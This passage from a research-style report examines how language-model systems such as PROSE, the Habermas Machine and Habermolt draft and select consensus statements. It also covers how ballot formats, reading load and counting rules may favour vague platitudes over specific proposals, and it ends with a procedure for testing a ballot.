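PROSE scored highest throughout, with averages 6% to 40% above the baselines'. The fixed-number slates did worse than PROSE even though they were two to three times as long as the limit set for the others. But on the obesity reviews, PROSE's lead over the fixed-number and topic-only slates could be due to chance. The topic-only slate did nearly as well as PROSE there, although the model had read none of the reviews, which suggests that predictable, generic opinions can score well on this measure.

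GPT-4o rated these statements, using a different prompt from the one PROSE used to choose statements, and no participant rated any of them. Boehmer and colleagues call GPT-4o's ratings a proxy for asking people. The test statements came from PROSE's own drafts, which may have favoured PROSE. But the two single-prompt baselines got the best possible matching under the evaluation ratings, while PROSE kept its own. Rematching PROSE in the same way would typically have raised its average by about 15%.

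The ratings also don't show that PROSE's slates were more specific. Its Bowling Green slate included proposals for traffic cameras and countywide internet as a public utility, but also the complaint that the city "desperately needs better traffic solutions". The clustering slate, which had a much lower average rating, included a proposal for a traffic circle at a named park. A short general complaint can match more people's comments than a detailed proposal, which may suit only the person who made it.

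Simpler methods also have problems. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of choosing a representative set from statements that people wrote. A ChatGPT model asked to pick the set in one go did worse than most other baselines, but the comparison is unreliable because the model sometimes returned too few statements. PROSE avoids such failures, but each of its slates took between 31 and 65 minutes and 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) also notes that generating slates this way takes many model calls.

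### From a slate to a decision

A slate shows which views people hold and roughly how common they are, but a council given S, M and V still doesn't know what speed limit to set. Boehmer and colleagues say their work is meant at most to inform decisions. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) notes that the process in the first *Generative Social Choice* study ended with the slate, whereas another project then refined the policies on its slate using participants' reasons for and against them.

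If the group votes on the slate to choose a single winner, V can still win an approval vote with a low threshold, and N can't win because it isn't on the slate. The slate is more useful as a source of clear positions. Someone can draft a compromise from them, and the group can then compare it with the original statements.

Organisers should be especially careful about asking people to vote for their favourite statement from a proportional slate. The process matches each statement to an equal number of people, so if everyone in the abortion study had voted for their matched statement, all five statements would have received 20 votes each. The three statements for broad legal access would have had 60 votes in total, but none of them would have won.

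## Reading load when the ballot holds many long texts

All the results so far assume that people read every statement before they vote. That is reasonable in the running example, where each statement is six words long, but a language model can write drafts of 150 words or more. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combines 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The table applies that speed to drafts of 150 words.

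| Number of drafts | Reading time | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 minutes | 6 |
| 16 | 10 minutes | 120 |
| 30 | 19 minutes | 435 |
| 64 | 40 minutes | 2,016 |

The Habermas Machine writes 64 drafts, but participants read only the four finalists. Reliably finding the right draft would require about 10,800 drafts under Chooi and colleagues' formula, and one person would need 113 hours to read them.

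Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress, which draws on Brysbaert's analysis. At those speeds, 16 drafts would take them between 8 and 14 minutes. A facilitator who read the drafts aloud at Brysbaert's average of 183 words a minute would need 13 minutes.

People can't simply read faster when they are short of time. A review of the research, *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, found little evidence that anyone reads very fast and still understands the text well. Brysbaert found no evidence that people can switch between separate reading speeds, except between reading a text and scanning it. A voter with five minutes for 16 drafts therefore has to skip about half the words.

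### What each ballot format adds

An approval or rating ballot requires one judgement per draft, which people can make while the text is fresh in their minds. A full ranking also requires comparisons between drafts. With 16 drafts there are 120 pairs, though nobody has to consider them all, because someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z doesn't need to compare X with Z. But 16 drafts can be put in about 21 trillion orders, and even a well-chosen comparison may rule out only half of the remaining orders, so some rankings take at least 45 comparisons. Ranking four drafts never takes more than five.

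A voter who reread both drafts for each of those 45 comparisons would read 13,500 words, which takes 57 minutes. She can skip most of that rereading because she remembers the drafts, though memory probably helps less when 16 drafts make similar points about the same question.

Organisers can ask people to rank only their top three or five. This avoids most of the comparisons, but the ballot no longer distinguishes drafts a person finds tolerable from drafts she strongly opposes, because she leaves both unranked.

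Points ballots always require comparisons too, and approval ballots do if people judge the drafts against each other.

### Experiments with short project descriptions

The closest evidence on voting effort comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023) describes ballot design as a trade-off between how much information ballots collect and how easy they are to use. The lists can be long (Warsaw's had 138 projects in 2023), but the items are short project descriptions, so this evidence is more about the effort of judging and recording preferences than the effort of reading.

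Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, recruited just over 1,800 people online and randomly assigned each of them to one of six ballot formats. Each person voted once, on a list of either 10 or 20 projects. Participants saw the titles and could click for a description, which ranged from "Building a dog park" to about 60 words on speed humps. The six formats were:

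- choosing up to a fixed number of favourites
- approving every project whose value reached a stated threshold
- choosing a set of projects that fitted the city's budget
- ranking all the projects by value
- ranking all the projects by value for money
- dividing 100 points among the projects

People who chose favourites spent the least time learning the format and voting. They also gave that format the highest ratings for ease and for expressing their preferences, although the difference in ease between it and dividing points was not statistically significant. Ranking by value for money took longest, followed by dividing points and approving projects above a threshold.

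The two approval formats gave very different results. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that the threshold was hard to use because everyone had to put their preferences on the same scale and few people had seen such a ballot before. To set the approval threshold, an organiser may do better with a plain instruction, such as "mark every statement you would like the council to adopt", than with a number.

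The researchers also tested how well people remembered the ballot they had just cast by asking them simple questions about it. On average, 58 of the roughly 75 people in each group passed. Those who had ranked the projects did best, and those who had divided points did worst. The pass rate was almost the same for 20 projects as for 10. But 20 short descriptions are much less to read than 16 long drafts.

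Yang and colleagues were less favourable to simple ballots. The students in their study found approving any number of projects the easiest of six formats, but recommended it least. Asked why they had ranked a format last, students said in 105 responses that unlimited approval didn't let them express their priorities clearly, and in 38 that it was overwhelming. How easy students found a format had almost no bearing on whether they recommended it.

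The limit on choices may help explain why the studies' results differ. Fairstein's participants could choose only a few favourites, while the students who felt overwhelmed could approve as many of the 24 projects as they liked and chose 10.6 on average. Yang and colleagues cite the Estonian city of Tartu, which found that fewer options could increase participation and eventually capped its list at 25 projects.

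Limiting the number of approvals also affects how well vague statements do. With a limit of two per person in the running example, M (20 mph near schools) gets seven approvals, V (safe streets) five, S (20 mph on all residential streets) four and N (more crossings) two. With a limit of three, V and M tie at nine. A tight limit makes it harder for a statement that people merely tolerate to win. But it doesn't help in the example with three equal camps, where everyone would use their second approval on the vague statement.

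### Longer ballots and unread text

In *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, Gelauff and Goel (2024) compared 121 ballots from a Stanford University platform that has hosted more than 150 real budgeting processes. Voters took longer when there were more projects, more choices to make or more text, but none of these features predicted a higher share of voters leaving before finishing.

The time estimates suggest that people didn't read most of the extra text. Each additional character of project description was associated with a 0.005 increase in median voting time. If the unit is seconds, which fits the size of the other estimates, 1,000 more characters went with five more seconds, or nine at the top of the confidence interval. Reading 1,000 characters, about 170 words, would take around 42 seconds at Brysbaert's average speed.

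This is an association across cities, and cities that write long descriptions may differ in other ways. Voters may also have sensibly ignored the details of projects that didn't interest them. Skipping details is riskier when every draft answers the same question and the details distinguish them.

Voting times are better evidence of skimming than abandonment rates, because someone who skims the texts and submits a ballot counts as having finished. A person who votes on 16 drafts of 150 words after two minutes has had time to read only about a fifth of the text at average speed.

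### How skimming could affect vague and specific drafts

People who skim might favour text that contains nothing to object to. The budgeting studies didn't test this, and a simple calculation shows that skimming could either help or hurt a vague draft.

Suppose each statement in the running example is part of a five-sentence draft, and only one sentence contains the specific proposal. Each person reads two sentences at random, so they have a 40% chance of seeing the proposal. If they miss it, the draft reads like V and they rate it 3.

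Skimming makes M's scores more like V's. When ratings are summed, M's expected total falls from 35 to 30.2, which cuts its lead over V from 8 points to about 3. At an approval threshold of 4, where M also led, its approvals fall from seven to an average of 2.8. At a threshold of 3, where M trailed V, its approvals rise from seven to 8.2, because members of camp C who miss the speed limit no longer object to it.

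Skimming would favour vague text more generally only if people noticed what they dislike much more readily than what they like. If camp C always noticed the limit, camps A and B would have to notice it no more than a fifth of the time for M to lose its lead on the sum. Drafters can reduce the risk by putting the proposal in the first sentence.

Skimming also makes the order of the drafts important. A voter with five minutes can read about eight drafts of 150 words, so if everyone starts at the top of a list of 16, nobody reads the last eight. On an approval ballot, an unread draft looks the same as a rejected one. Organisers can shuffle the list for each voter and add a "not read" option, both of which take little effort. Voters who see length as a sign of care might favour longer drafts, which would reward padding.

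### Fewer or shorter drafts

The simplest remedy is to put fewer statements on the ballot, but this may remove the compromise that would have beaten the vague statement. In the running example, V loses to M but beats both S and N. If the organiser keeps two of the four statements at random and holds a majority vote, V wins in two of the six possible pairings, though it would not win a majority vote against the full list.

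Shortening the drafts keeps all the options on the ballot. Cutting 16 drafts from 150 words to 50 reduces the reading time from ten minutes to less than three and a half. Whether it also makes the drafts vaguer depends on what the drafter cuts. Consider this proposal:

"The council should set a 20 mph limit on streets within 300 metres of a school from next September, pay for the signs from the parking fund, and exempt main bus routes."

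The proposal names an actor, a limit, a distance, a date, a source of money and an exception in 32 words. A 150-word version could add reasons and background. Cutting these would leave the commitments intact, though the reasons might have persuaded some opponents. Shortening the proposal to "20 mph near schools" removes most of the commitments, and PROSE went even further when it ended a slate with "Disappointing".

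To avoid losing details when a statement is shortened, organisers can tell the generator to keep every actor, number, date and condition, and then check the short version against a list of those in the original.

They can also avoid repeating text that the drafts share. If 16 drafts have 100 words in common and differ in the other 50, showing the common part once reduces the reading from 2,400 words to 900, or just under four minutes. This also draws attention to the differences between the drafts.

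Hiding the details behind a link, as the interface in Fairstein's study did, makes the ballot look shorter. But people who don't click vote only on the title, and may approve conditions they have never seen.

### Showing each person only some of the drafts

Large groups can divide up the reading. If everyone reads a random four of the 16 drafts, the reading takes each person two and a half minutes, and about a quarter of the group reads each draft. With 1,000 people, that gives about 250 judgements per draft, enough to estimate its approval rate to within about 5 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. With 100 people, the margin is 17 points. In a group of five, some drafts might have no readers.

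This works for approval counts and average ratings, but not for rules that depend on the most dissatisfied person. If only four of the nine people in the running example read M, there is a 28% chance that neither member of camp C is among them. M's lowest rating would then be 4 instead of 2, and M would beat V only because nobody who objected to M had read it.

Choosing a slate is harder still, because the organiser needs to know which statements appeal to the same people. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, give an example with three statements. Half of the voters approve only the first, and the other half approve the second and the third. If nobody votes on more than one of the three, each gets 50% approval and the organiser can't tell them apart. A slate of two must include the first statement to represent everybody, but choosing two at random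 leaves it out a third of the time.

If organisers decide in advance which statements each person will see, they may need an impractical number of voters. Halpern and colleagues show that for some slate sizes, the number needed to guarantee even a basic form of representation grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the statements would multiply the requirement by about 2,000. This worst-case result helps explain why the researchers recommend adaptive methods, which use earlier votes to decide what to show the next person.

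The researchers simulated this with 13 Polis discussions that had between 31 and 1,719 comments, giving each voter 20 of them. In a Polis discussion on ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants had voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 comments. The best adaptive method passed the researchers' test of proportional representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the comments with the most approvals passed in only 62%, even with everyone's votes available. Some of those votes were the researchers' estimates, because the original participants hadn't voted on every comment.

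Adaptive methods let early voters influence what later voters see, and a statement submitted late may get too few votes to be judged fairly. Voters may also still have a lot to read, since 20 drafts of 150 words would take almost 13 minutes to read.

Halpern and colleagues also removed every comment that more than 60% of participants approved. Some comments had almost universal approval and would have made the test of representation trivial to pass. They suggest that organisers might do the same to learn about opinions beyond uncontroversial issues. This would remove popular platitudes, but also specific proposals with broad support, such as the ceasefire demand in the vote that Konya and colleagues ran.

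In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) looked for slates that give as many people as possible at least one statement they approve. A vague statement can easily meet this aim. In the running example, V alone covers all nine people at a threshold of 3 but nobody at 4, where M and N together cover everyone.

Lindeboom and colleagues also compared missing answers with wrong ones. If the answers are accurate but incomplete, an adaptive method needs a number of questions roughly proportional to the number of statements. If each answer has a small chance of being wrong, it needs roughly the number of statements times the number of people, about the same as asking everyone about every statement. Lindeboom and colleagues expect people to become less accurate when they have to answer many questions, but didn't test this. If so,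 it is better to ask each person a few questions that she will answer carefully.

Another option is to have a random part of the group read everything, though everyone else then loses their vote on the drafts. When Fairstein and colleagues counted votes with a proportional rule called equal shares, using only 25% to 50% of the voters rarely changed which projects won. The usual method, which funds the projects with the most votes, was less stable.

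### Asking about two drafts at a time

Choosing the better of two drafts is simpler than ranking 16. Fairstein and colleagues found that ranking every project by value for money was the slowest format, whereas an earlier study by Goel and others had found value-for-money comparisons less demanding than other formats. Fairstein's group suggests that the results may differ because the earlier study used pairs instead of a full ranking.

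However, comparing pairs saves little reading when the texts are long. Eight pairs with no repeated draft contain all 16 drafts, so they take the same ten minutes to read. If 100 people gave 20 answers for each of the 120 pairs, each person would have to judge 24 pairs, or about 30 minutes of reading.

Organisers can ask for fewer answers if they only need each draft's overall share of wins. If random people in the running example choose between random pairs, M wins 70% of its comparisons on average, S 56%, V 52% and N 22%. These shares are the Borda points divided by 27, so the method has the same weaknesses as the Borda count, including sensitivity to near-duplicates.

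### Using predicted ballots to make a shortlist

Predicting ballots can reduce the reading most, because people then vote only on a shortlist. The model Fish and colleagues used in *Generative Social Choice* had an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-level scale and ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly.

Some of those pairs compared the ratings of different people. When the same person had rated two statements differently, the model ordered them correctly 87.4% of the time, which is the more relevant figure for a single person's ballot. At that rate, a predicted ranking of four drafts would have an average of 0.8 pairs in the wrong order, and a ranking of 16 would have 15. There could be more errors with drafts that aim at common ground, since they are probably harder to tell apart than the distinct positions on abortion used in the test.

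The model also needed each person's written answers and explanations, from a survey that took a median of 26 minutes. Someone could read about 41 drafts of 150 words in that time. Predicted ballots save time overall only if the group needs the written opinions anyway or the generator produces very many drafts.

Specific drafts may be especially likely to drop out at this stage because GPT-4o tends to predict high ratings for generic ones. People can't correct such an error if the better draft never reaches their ballot. An organiser can reserve one of the final places for the draft with the most concrete commitments, whatever its predicted score.

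## Testing whether a ballot rewards vague statements

Votes alone don't show whether a statement won because it was a good proposal or because it contained nothing to object to. To find out, an organiser has to score how specific each statement is, separately from how many people liked it.

Ravi and colleagues scored the policies that students wrote in Agora from 0 to 3 for specificity. A policy gets 0 if it is an aspiration anyone could share, such as "Hiring should be fair to everyone". It gets 1 for a direction without details, 2 for at least one concrete number or condition, and 3 for several, usually including who pays, who enforces the policy or when it starts.

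The scale in *Habermolt* measures what the paper calls actionability, from 1 to 5. A level 1 statement is pure principle. A level 2 statement names a kind of action but not who takes it or what counts as compliance, and a level 3 statement is a concrete measure that lacks something important, such as a deadline. A civil servant could draft a regulation from a level 4 statement without further interpretation, and a level 5 statement reads like existing law.

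Applied to street safety, the two scales would probably give these scores:

| Statement | Scale of 0–3 | Scale of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| V: "Streets should be safe for everyone" | 0 | 1 |
| N: no new limits but more crossings | 1 | 2 |
| S: 20 mph on all residential streets | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| The 32-word school proposal, with an actor, a date and a source of money | 3 | 4 |

The descriptions of the levels matter. The first scoring prompt for *Habermolt* didn't define them, and 95% of the scores from one of the two scoring models were 2. Scores like these would show no difference between two ballots even if one chose much vaguer statements. The researchers then wrote the definitions and scored everything again.

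Ravi's team also used a language model as the scorer. Two people first scored 12 pilot statements, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions. The model's scores for specificity then agreed closely with theirs (Cohen's kappa was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the team had used the same 12 statements to refine the instructions, so agreement on new statements could be lower.

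Both scales count details, but readers can still disagree about what a detailed text allows. For example, "Traffic must slow to a reasonable speed by 1 May" includes a date, yet a driver and a cyclist could have very different ideas of a reasonable speed.

### Students who wrote for predicted support

In Agora, students revised their policies until average predicted support reached 70% to 75%, whether or not they could hear people's reasons. Ravi and colleagues also gave each policy a composite quality score:

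Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P)/3

Here V is 1 for a genuine policy statement and 0 for nonsense, and S is specificity from 0 to 3. J is justification from 0 to 2, and P is 1 if the statement acknowledges competing concerns and 0 if it doesn't. Students who could hear the reasons averaged 0.46, compared with 0.35 for those who saw only the numbers. The p-value was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

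This gap in quality is weak evidence about vagueness. Students who heard the reasons acknowledged other perspectives more often (0.59 against 0.31), which alone accounts for about four fifths of the gap. The small difference in specificity adds only about 0.01.

The composite score can favour a platitude over a specific proposal. "Streets should be safe for everyone, while respecting the needs of drivers" would get zero for specificity and justification but full marks for acknowledging other concerns, giving it a score of 0.33. The bare proposal for 20 mph on all residential streets would get 0.22. Organisers should therefore look at specificity by itself.

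The topic affected specificity much more than hearing the reasons did. Specificity, rescaled to 0–100, averaged 68 on the minimum wage and 44 on hiring among students who heard the reasons, and 62 and 42 among those who didn't. Answering a question about wages almost requires giving a number. Everyone also wrote about wages first, so tiredness may explain some of the gap.

The interviews with students suggest that writing to win support doesn't always mean removing detail. One student who saw only the numbers described "trying to convolute the statement". A student who could hear the reasons responded to worries about skilled workers by proposing a tiered policy, with a higher minimum wage for first responders. Another added a subsidy for small businesses, but was frustrated that the model "acted like it never existed".

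The students were raising an average of predicted ratings from 0 to 100, which works like a sum of ratings rather than an approval vote. Suppose everyone rates one draft 70, while 70% of people rate another 100 and the rest rate it 0. Both drafts average 70. If people approve any draft they rate above 60, the first wins with 100% approval to the second's 70%. If the threshold is 80, the first gets no approvals and the second wins with the same 70%.

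The predictions are another weak point. They matched how interviewees had voted on two policies 82% of the time, but Ravi's team didn't check whether they also matched how the same people would respond to a vaguer rewording. If the model rates generic text too highly, as GPT-4o did in PROSE, students could have learned to write statements that score well with the model instead of with the public.

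The specificity figures are also averages over all of each student's drafts, so they can't show whether the text became vaguer as support rose. A better test would compare first and last drafts, and add a group of students who get no bonus for support and are asked to write the policy they most want adopted.

### Ten ways of producing a statement

Habermolt, a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, shows how much a generator's instructions matter compared with the counting rule. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, which it uses to write opinions and statements and to rank the statements. The platform counts the rankings with the Schulze method.

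The instructions to Habermolt's agents discourage vagueness. The prompt for writing a statement calls for common ground that is "specific and actionable", and the prompt for ranking includes "Rank vague statements LOW". Human voters rarely get such an instruction, so Habermolt's results may understate how well vague statements would do with them.

The platform's handling of new statements could work against this. It puts each new statement in the middle of an agent's list until that agent returns to update its ranking. Suppose three equal camps have each proposed one measure and rank their own first. A fourth statement placed second on every list beats each of the others by two camps to one, so it becomes the winner before any agent has judged it. Any new text can therefore start with the kind of broad, lukewarm support that a platitude gets.

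*Habermolt* compares ten methods on the same ten deliberations. Three differed only in the instructions for writing a statement in one call, and two differed only in how they counted the live platform's rankings. The rest used other sets of drafts, including some that agents had based on their own users' opinions.

The judges were two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each agent, the judge compared a method's statement with the baseline, which was written in one call with the standard instructions. The first pair of columns shows how often the judge chose the method's statement as closer to the user's view, excluding cases where its answer changed with the order of the two texts. The table shows seven of the ten methods.

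| Method | Closer than baseline (GPT) | Closer than baseline (Claude) | Actionability (GPT) | Actionability (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, standard instructions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One call, "be specific" | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One call, strongest position | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Live rankings, Schulze | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Live rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
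| Agents rank 15 varied drafts | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Most disagreeable draft | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The Bradley–Terry method gives each statement a strength, so that any two statements' strengths predict how often agents rank one above the other. Replacing Schulze with Bradley–Terry raised actionability by only 0.1 points, while telling the model to be specific raised it by 2.1 points according to one judge and 1.5 according to the other. An organiser of a similar vote would therefore gain far more from changing the prompt than from changing how rankings are counted. Both methods used rankings, so the comparison doesn't show how approval or rating ballots would have affected actionability.

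Controversy is a poor substitute for a specificity score, because a statement can divide people sharply and still give a council nothing to carry out. The "strongest position" prompt called for something that a substantial minority held passionately and that someone could disagree with, yet its statements were slightly less actionable than the baseline. Choosing the draft that a model found most disagreeable didn't help much either.

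GPT's and Claude's ratings differ on how much representativeness is lost when a statement is more actionable. Compared with the live Schulze winner, the "be specific" statement gained 1.7 points of actionability and lost 0.36 points of representativeness in GPT's ratings. In Claude's, it gained 1.4 and lost only 0.06. The loss is therefore either large or close to zero, depending on which model is right. Asking the users would settle this, but the comparison relied on the models' ratings.

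The agents' opinions may also have been less varied than their users'. When agents wrote from their notes without a new interview, their opinions were more alike, and in one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. A generator given nearly identical opinions has few details for writing a specific statement.

### A generator trained on people's ratings

The earliest of these systems already built a rule for combining people's scores into the generator. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked groups of British participants to write opinions on political questions and rate machine-written statements on two seven-point scales, one for agreement and one for quality. Training had three steps:

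1. The generator wrote statements from a group's opinions, and the participants rated them.
2. The researchers trained the generator further on the statements that people had rated high in quality.
3. They trained a second model to predict which of two statements a person would agree with more, given her written opinion.

The researchers did these steps twice. For each final statement, the generator wrote 16 drafts, the second model predicted each person's agreement, and the system kept the draft with the highest group score.

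People filled in rating ballots, but the researchers trained the prediction model only on which statement in each pair was rated higher. They also discarded pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less. The training data therefore left out any drop from "strongly agree" to "agree", although losing strong supporters is one of the few disadvantages a vague statement might have.

The group score came from a family of formulas called social welfare functions. If uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement and n is the number of people, then

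W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))/n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. At α = 0, the score is the ordinary average. At α = 1, it is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n people's scores. As α grows further, the score approaches the lowest individual score.

In the running example, all nine people rate the platitude, V, at 3, so it scores 3 at every α. The specific compromise, M (20 mph near schools), scores 3.89 at α = 0, 3.69 at α = 1 and 3.46 at α = 2. It drops below V at an α of about 4, because a higher α gives more weight to camp C's low rating of M.

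Bakker and colleagues tested this with real groups by comparing statements chosen by the average, the product and the lowest of the predicted scores. Only one difference exceeded chance, and it was the opposite of what would be expected. Statements chosen by their average did better on the lowest rating than those chosen by their lowest predicted score. The researchers suggest that statements with a high average already suited the most dissatisfied members fairly well. The choice of formula also matters little if all 16 drafts are similar.

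This doesn't show that the formulas reward vague text equally, because nobody measured how specific the statements were. One published example, which the researchers picked at random from those on divisive questions, is about speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits in some places, "like 30mph in built up areas", and better enforcement. Another wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, and a third was mostly happy with things as they were. The resulting statement called current limits appropriate and asked for stricter enforcement, especially near schools, and more education about speeding. It takes a position that some people would reject, but it leaves out the 30mph figure, the only number in the three opinions.

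The experiment included a check for generic text. For some statements, the researchers left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group. The excluded members agreed less with the resulting statement, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. A purely generic statement should suit everyone equally, whether or not the generator was given their opinion, so these statements must have contained something specific to the people whose opinions were included.

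### Searching word by word for the least satisfied person

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson apply a group score while the text is being written, whereas Bakker's system chose among finished drafts. For each person, a language model prompted with that person's opinion estimates how likely they would be to write each possible next word or part of a word. The method searches for the text whose lowest score from any one person is as high as possible.

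Their own illustration has one person who wants solar power and one who wants nuclear power. They give these invented scores to three possible statements:

| Statement | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diverse mix of clean energy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Clean energy, with solar first | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Nuclear power | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The diverse mix wins, although it leaves open what anyone should build. It wins because the example assumes that both people like it about as much as their own proposals, or more. It also has the highest sum, so its win here doesn't depend on the focus on the least satisfied person.

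Blair and Larson point out that searching can produce vague text. If the system considers only the next word, and someone objects to each informative word, it may pick an uninformative one. Looking several words ahead can help. For example, "20 mph" might seem unacceptable to camp C until the system considers that "outside schools at opening time" could follow.

Their main method, beam search, keeps the four best unfinished texts at each step. On three questions from the Habermas Machine data, they measured how unlikely each statement was under the least satisfied person's model (lower is better). Beam search averaged 2.87, and picking the best of four complete drafts averaged 6.35. However, beam search optimises almost the same measure that the researchers report. In another comparison by Blair and Larson, GPT-4.1 ranked statements from six methods on each person's behalf. Beam search had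 an average worst rank of 5.07, which was worse than the 3.33 for picking the best of 50 complete drafts.

The researchers also ran three methods on comments from the 41 Bowling Green participants. Beam search had the best score, 3.29, for a text about affordable housing, public transport, mental health and "upgrading our roads and traffic-management systems". A simplified version of the Habermas Machine had the worst, 14.08, but only its text proposed traffic cameras, and it also mentioned tenants' rights and parking rules.

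This was a single run on one topic, but it is what we would expect if the measure favours generic text. A detail that one resident mentioned is unlikely under the models of the other 40, while a call for better roads is likely under all 41. The cause could also be the decision to focus on the least satisfied person. To find out which it is, someone would have to repeat the search, maximising the average score instead, and compare how specific the two sets of statements are.

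### A test with a planted platitude

Organisers can check their own ballot and generator before a real vote. They need a trial group, a specificity scale with defined levels, and some drafts whose vagueness they already know:

1. Choose at least a dozen questions, including some that don't naturally call for a number.
2. Add a known platitude and a specific rival to the generator's drafts on each question. Match their length and style, and base the rival on a position that a fair share of the group holds.
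3. Write down which counting rules and approval thresholds to compare, before anyone sees the results.
4. Shuffle the drafts for each person and collect ratings, using the question and scale planned for the real vote.
5. Recount the ratings as approvals at several thresholds and as rankings. Where a person gives two drafts the same rating, count half a vote for each in that pair.
6. Ask two people to score every draft for specificity without knowing who wrote it or how it did in the vote.
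7. Tune the generator to do well under the planned ballot, and repeat the test with new people and a mix of old and new questions.

The vague statement added to the ballot as a test has to sound like an answer, because people might reject a line that merely calls the topic controversial for not answering the question. Fish and colleagues built a filter to catch such lines, but it might let through "Streets should be safe for everyone" because that expresses an opinion. Such a filter is useful for removing empty drafts but can't replace a specificity score.

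Participants should know that the trial includes test drafts, and the organiser shouldn't adopt a winner from it.

In the running example, raising the approval threshold from 3 to 4 would make M win instead of V, and the winner's specificity score would rise from 0 to 2. An organiser who had planned to count every rating of 3 or more as approval would then have a reason to raise the threshold or reword the question.

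A single question can't show much, because each count produces just one winner. Suppose two counts choose different winners on five questions, and the approval winner is vaguer every time. If there were no tendency either way, a result this lopsided in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time, or about 3% for six out of six. The counts will often agree, so the test needs at least a dozen questions.

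The organiser should compare each winner with the average draft on the same ballot, as well as with the winners under other counts. Suppose that before tuning, the drafts average 1.8 on the 0-to-3 specificity scale and the winners 1.6. After tuning, the drafts average 1.0 and the winners 0.9. The vote lowers specificity by only 0.2 before tuning and 0.1 afterwards, while the drafts' average has fallen by 0.8. Changing the counting rule would do little to reverse that fall, because most of the specific drafts never reach the ballot.

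Tuning a generator could make its text vaguer whatever score it is tuned on. To check this, the organiser can tune a second copy of the generator on another score, such as the sum of ratings instead of approvals, with the same number of drafts and amount of training. If only the copy tuned for approvals becomes vaguer, the approval ballot is the likely cause.

### What recounting can't show

A recount relies on the assumption that people would express the same opinions on a different ballot. It also applies one approval threshold to everyone, but someone who rates V 3 out of 6 hasn't said whether she would approve it.

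The ballot format may also change how people read the drafts. Ranking forces them to compare drafts, and they may notice that one is empty only when they see it beside a concrete proposal. People who rate drafts one at a time could miss this. Some formats give people more reason than others to exaggerate their preferences.

The planted drafts can affect the vote, because people who judge drafts against each other may shift their thresholds when the list changes. The organiser should therefore use the same planted drafts in every version of the test.

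The organiser can test this directly by assigning people at random to different ballot formats and showing them all the same drafts. The organiser then compares the approvals one group gave with approvals recounted from another group's ratings. If the two match at some threshold for the platitude, the specific rival and the other drafts, recounting is probably good enough for later votes. When small groups each choose their own statement, the organiser should assign whole groups to a format, because the outcome to compare is each group's winner.

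This takes many more people than a recount. An organiser needs nearly 400 people for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting that a platitude gets 60% approval under one format and 50% under another.

Tessler's and Fish's teams ran experiments on machine-written statements but didn't compare formats in this way. Konya and colleagues had the same people rate and rank the same statements, so one answer may have influenced the other. Fairstein and colleagues did assign people to formats at random, but the ballots listed city projects that were already specific, such as a dog park.
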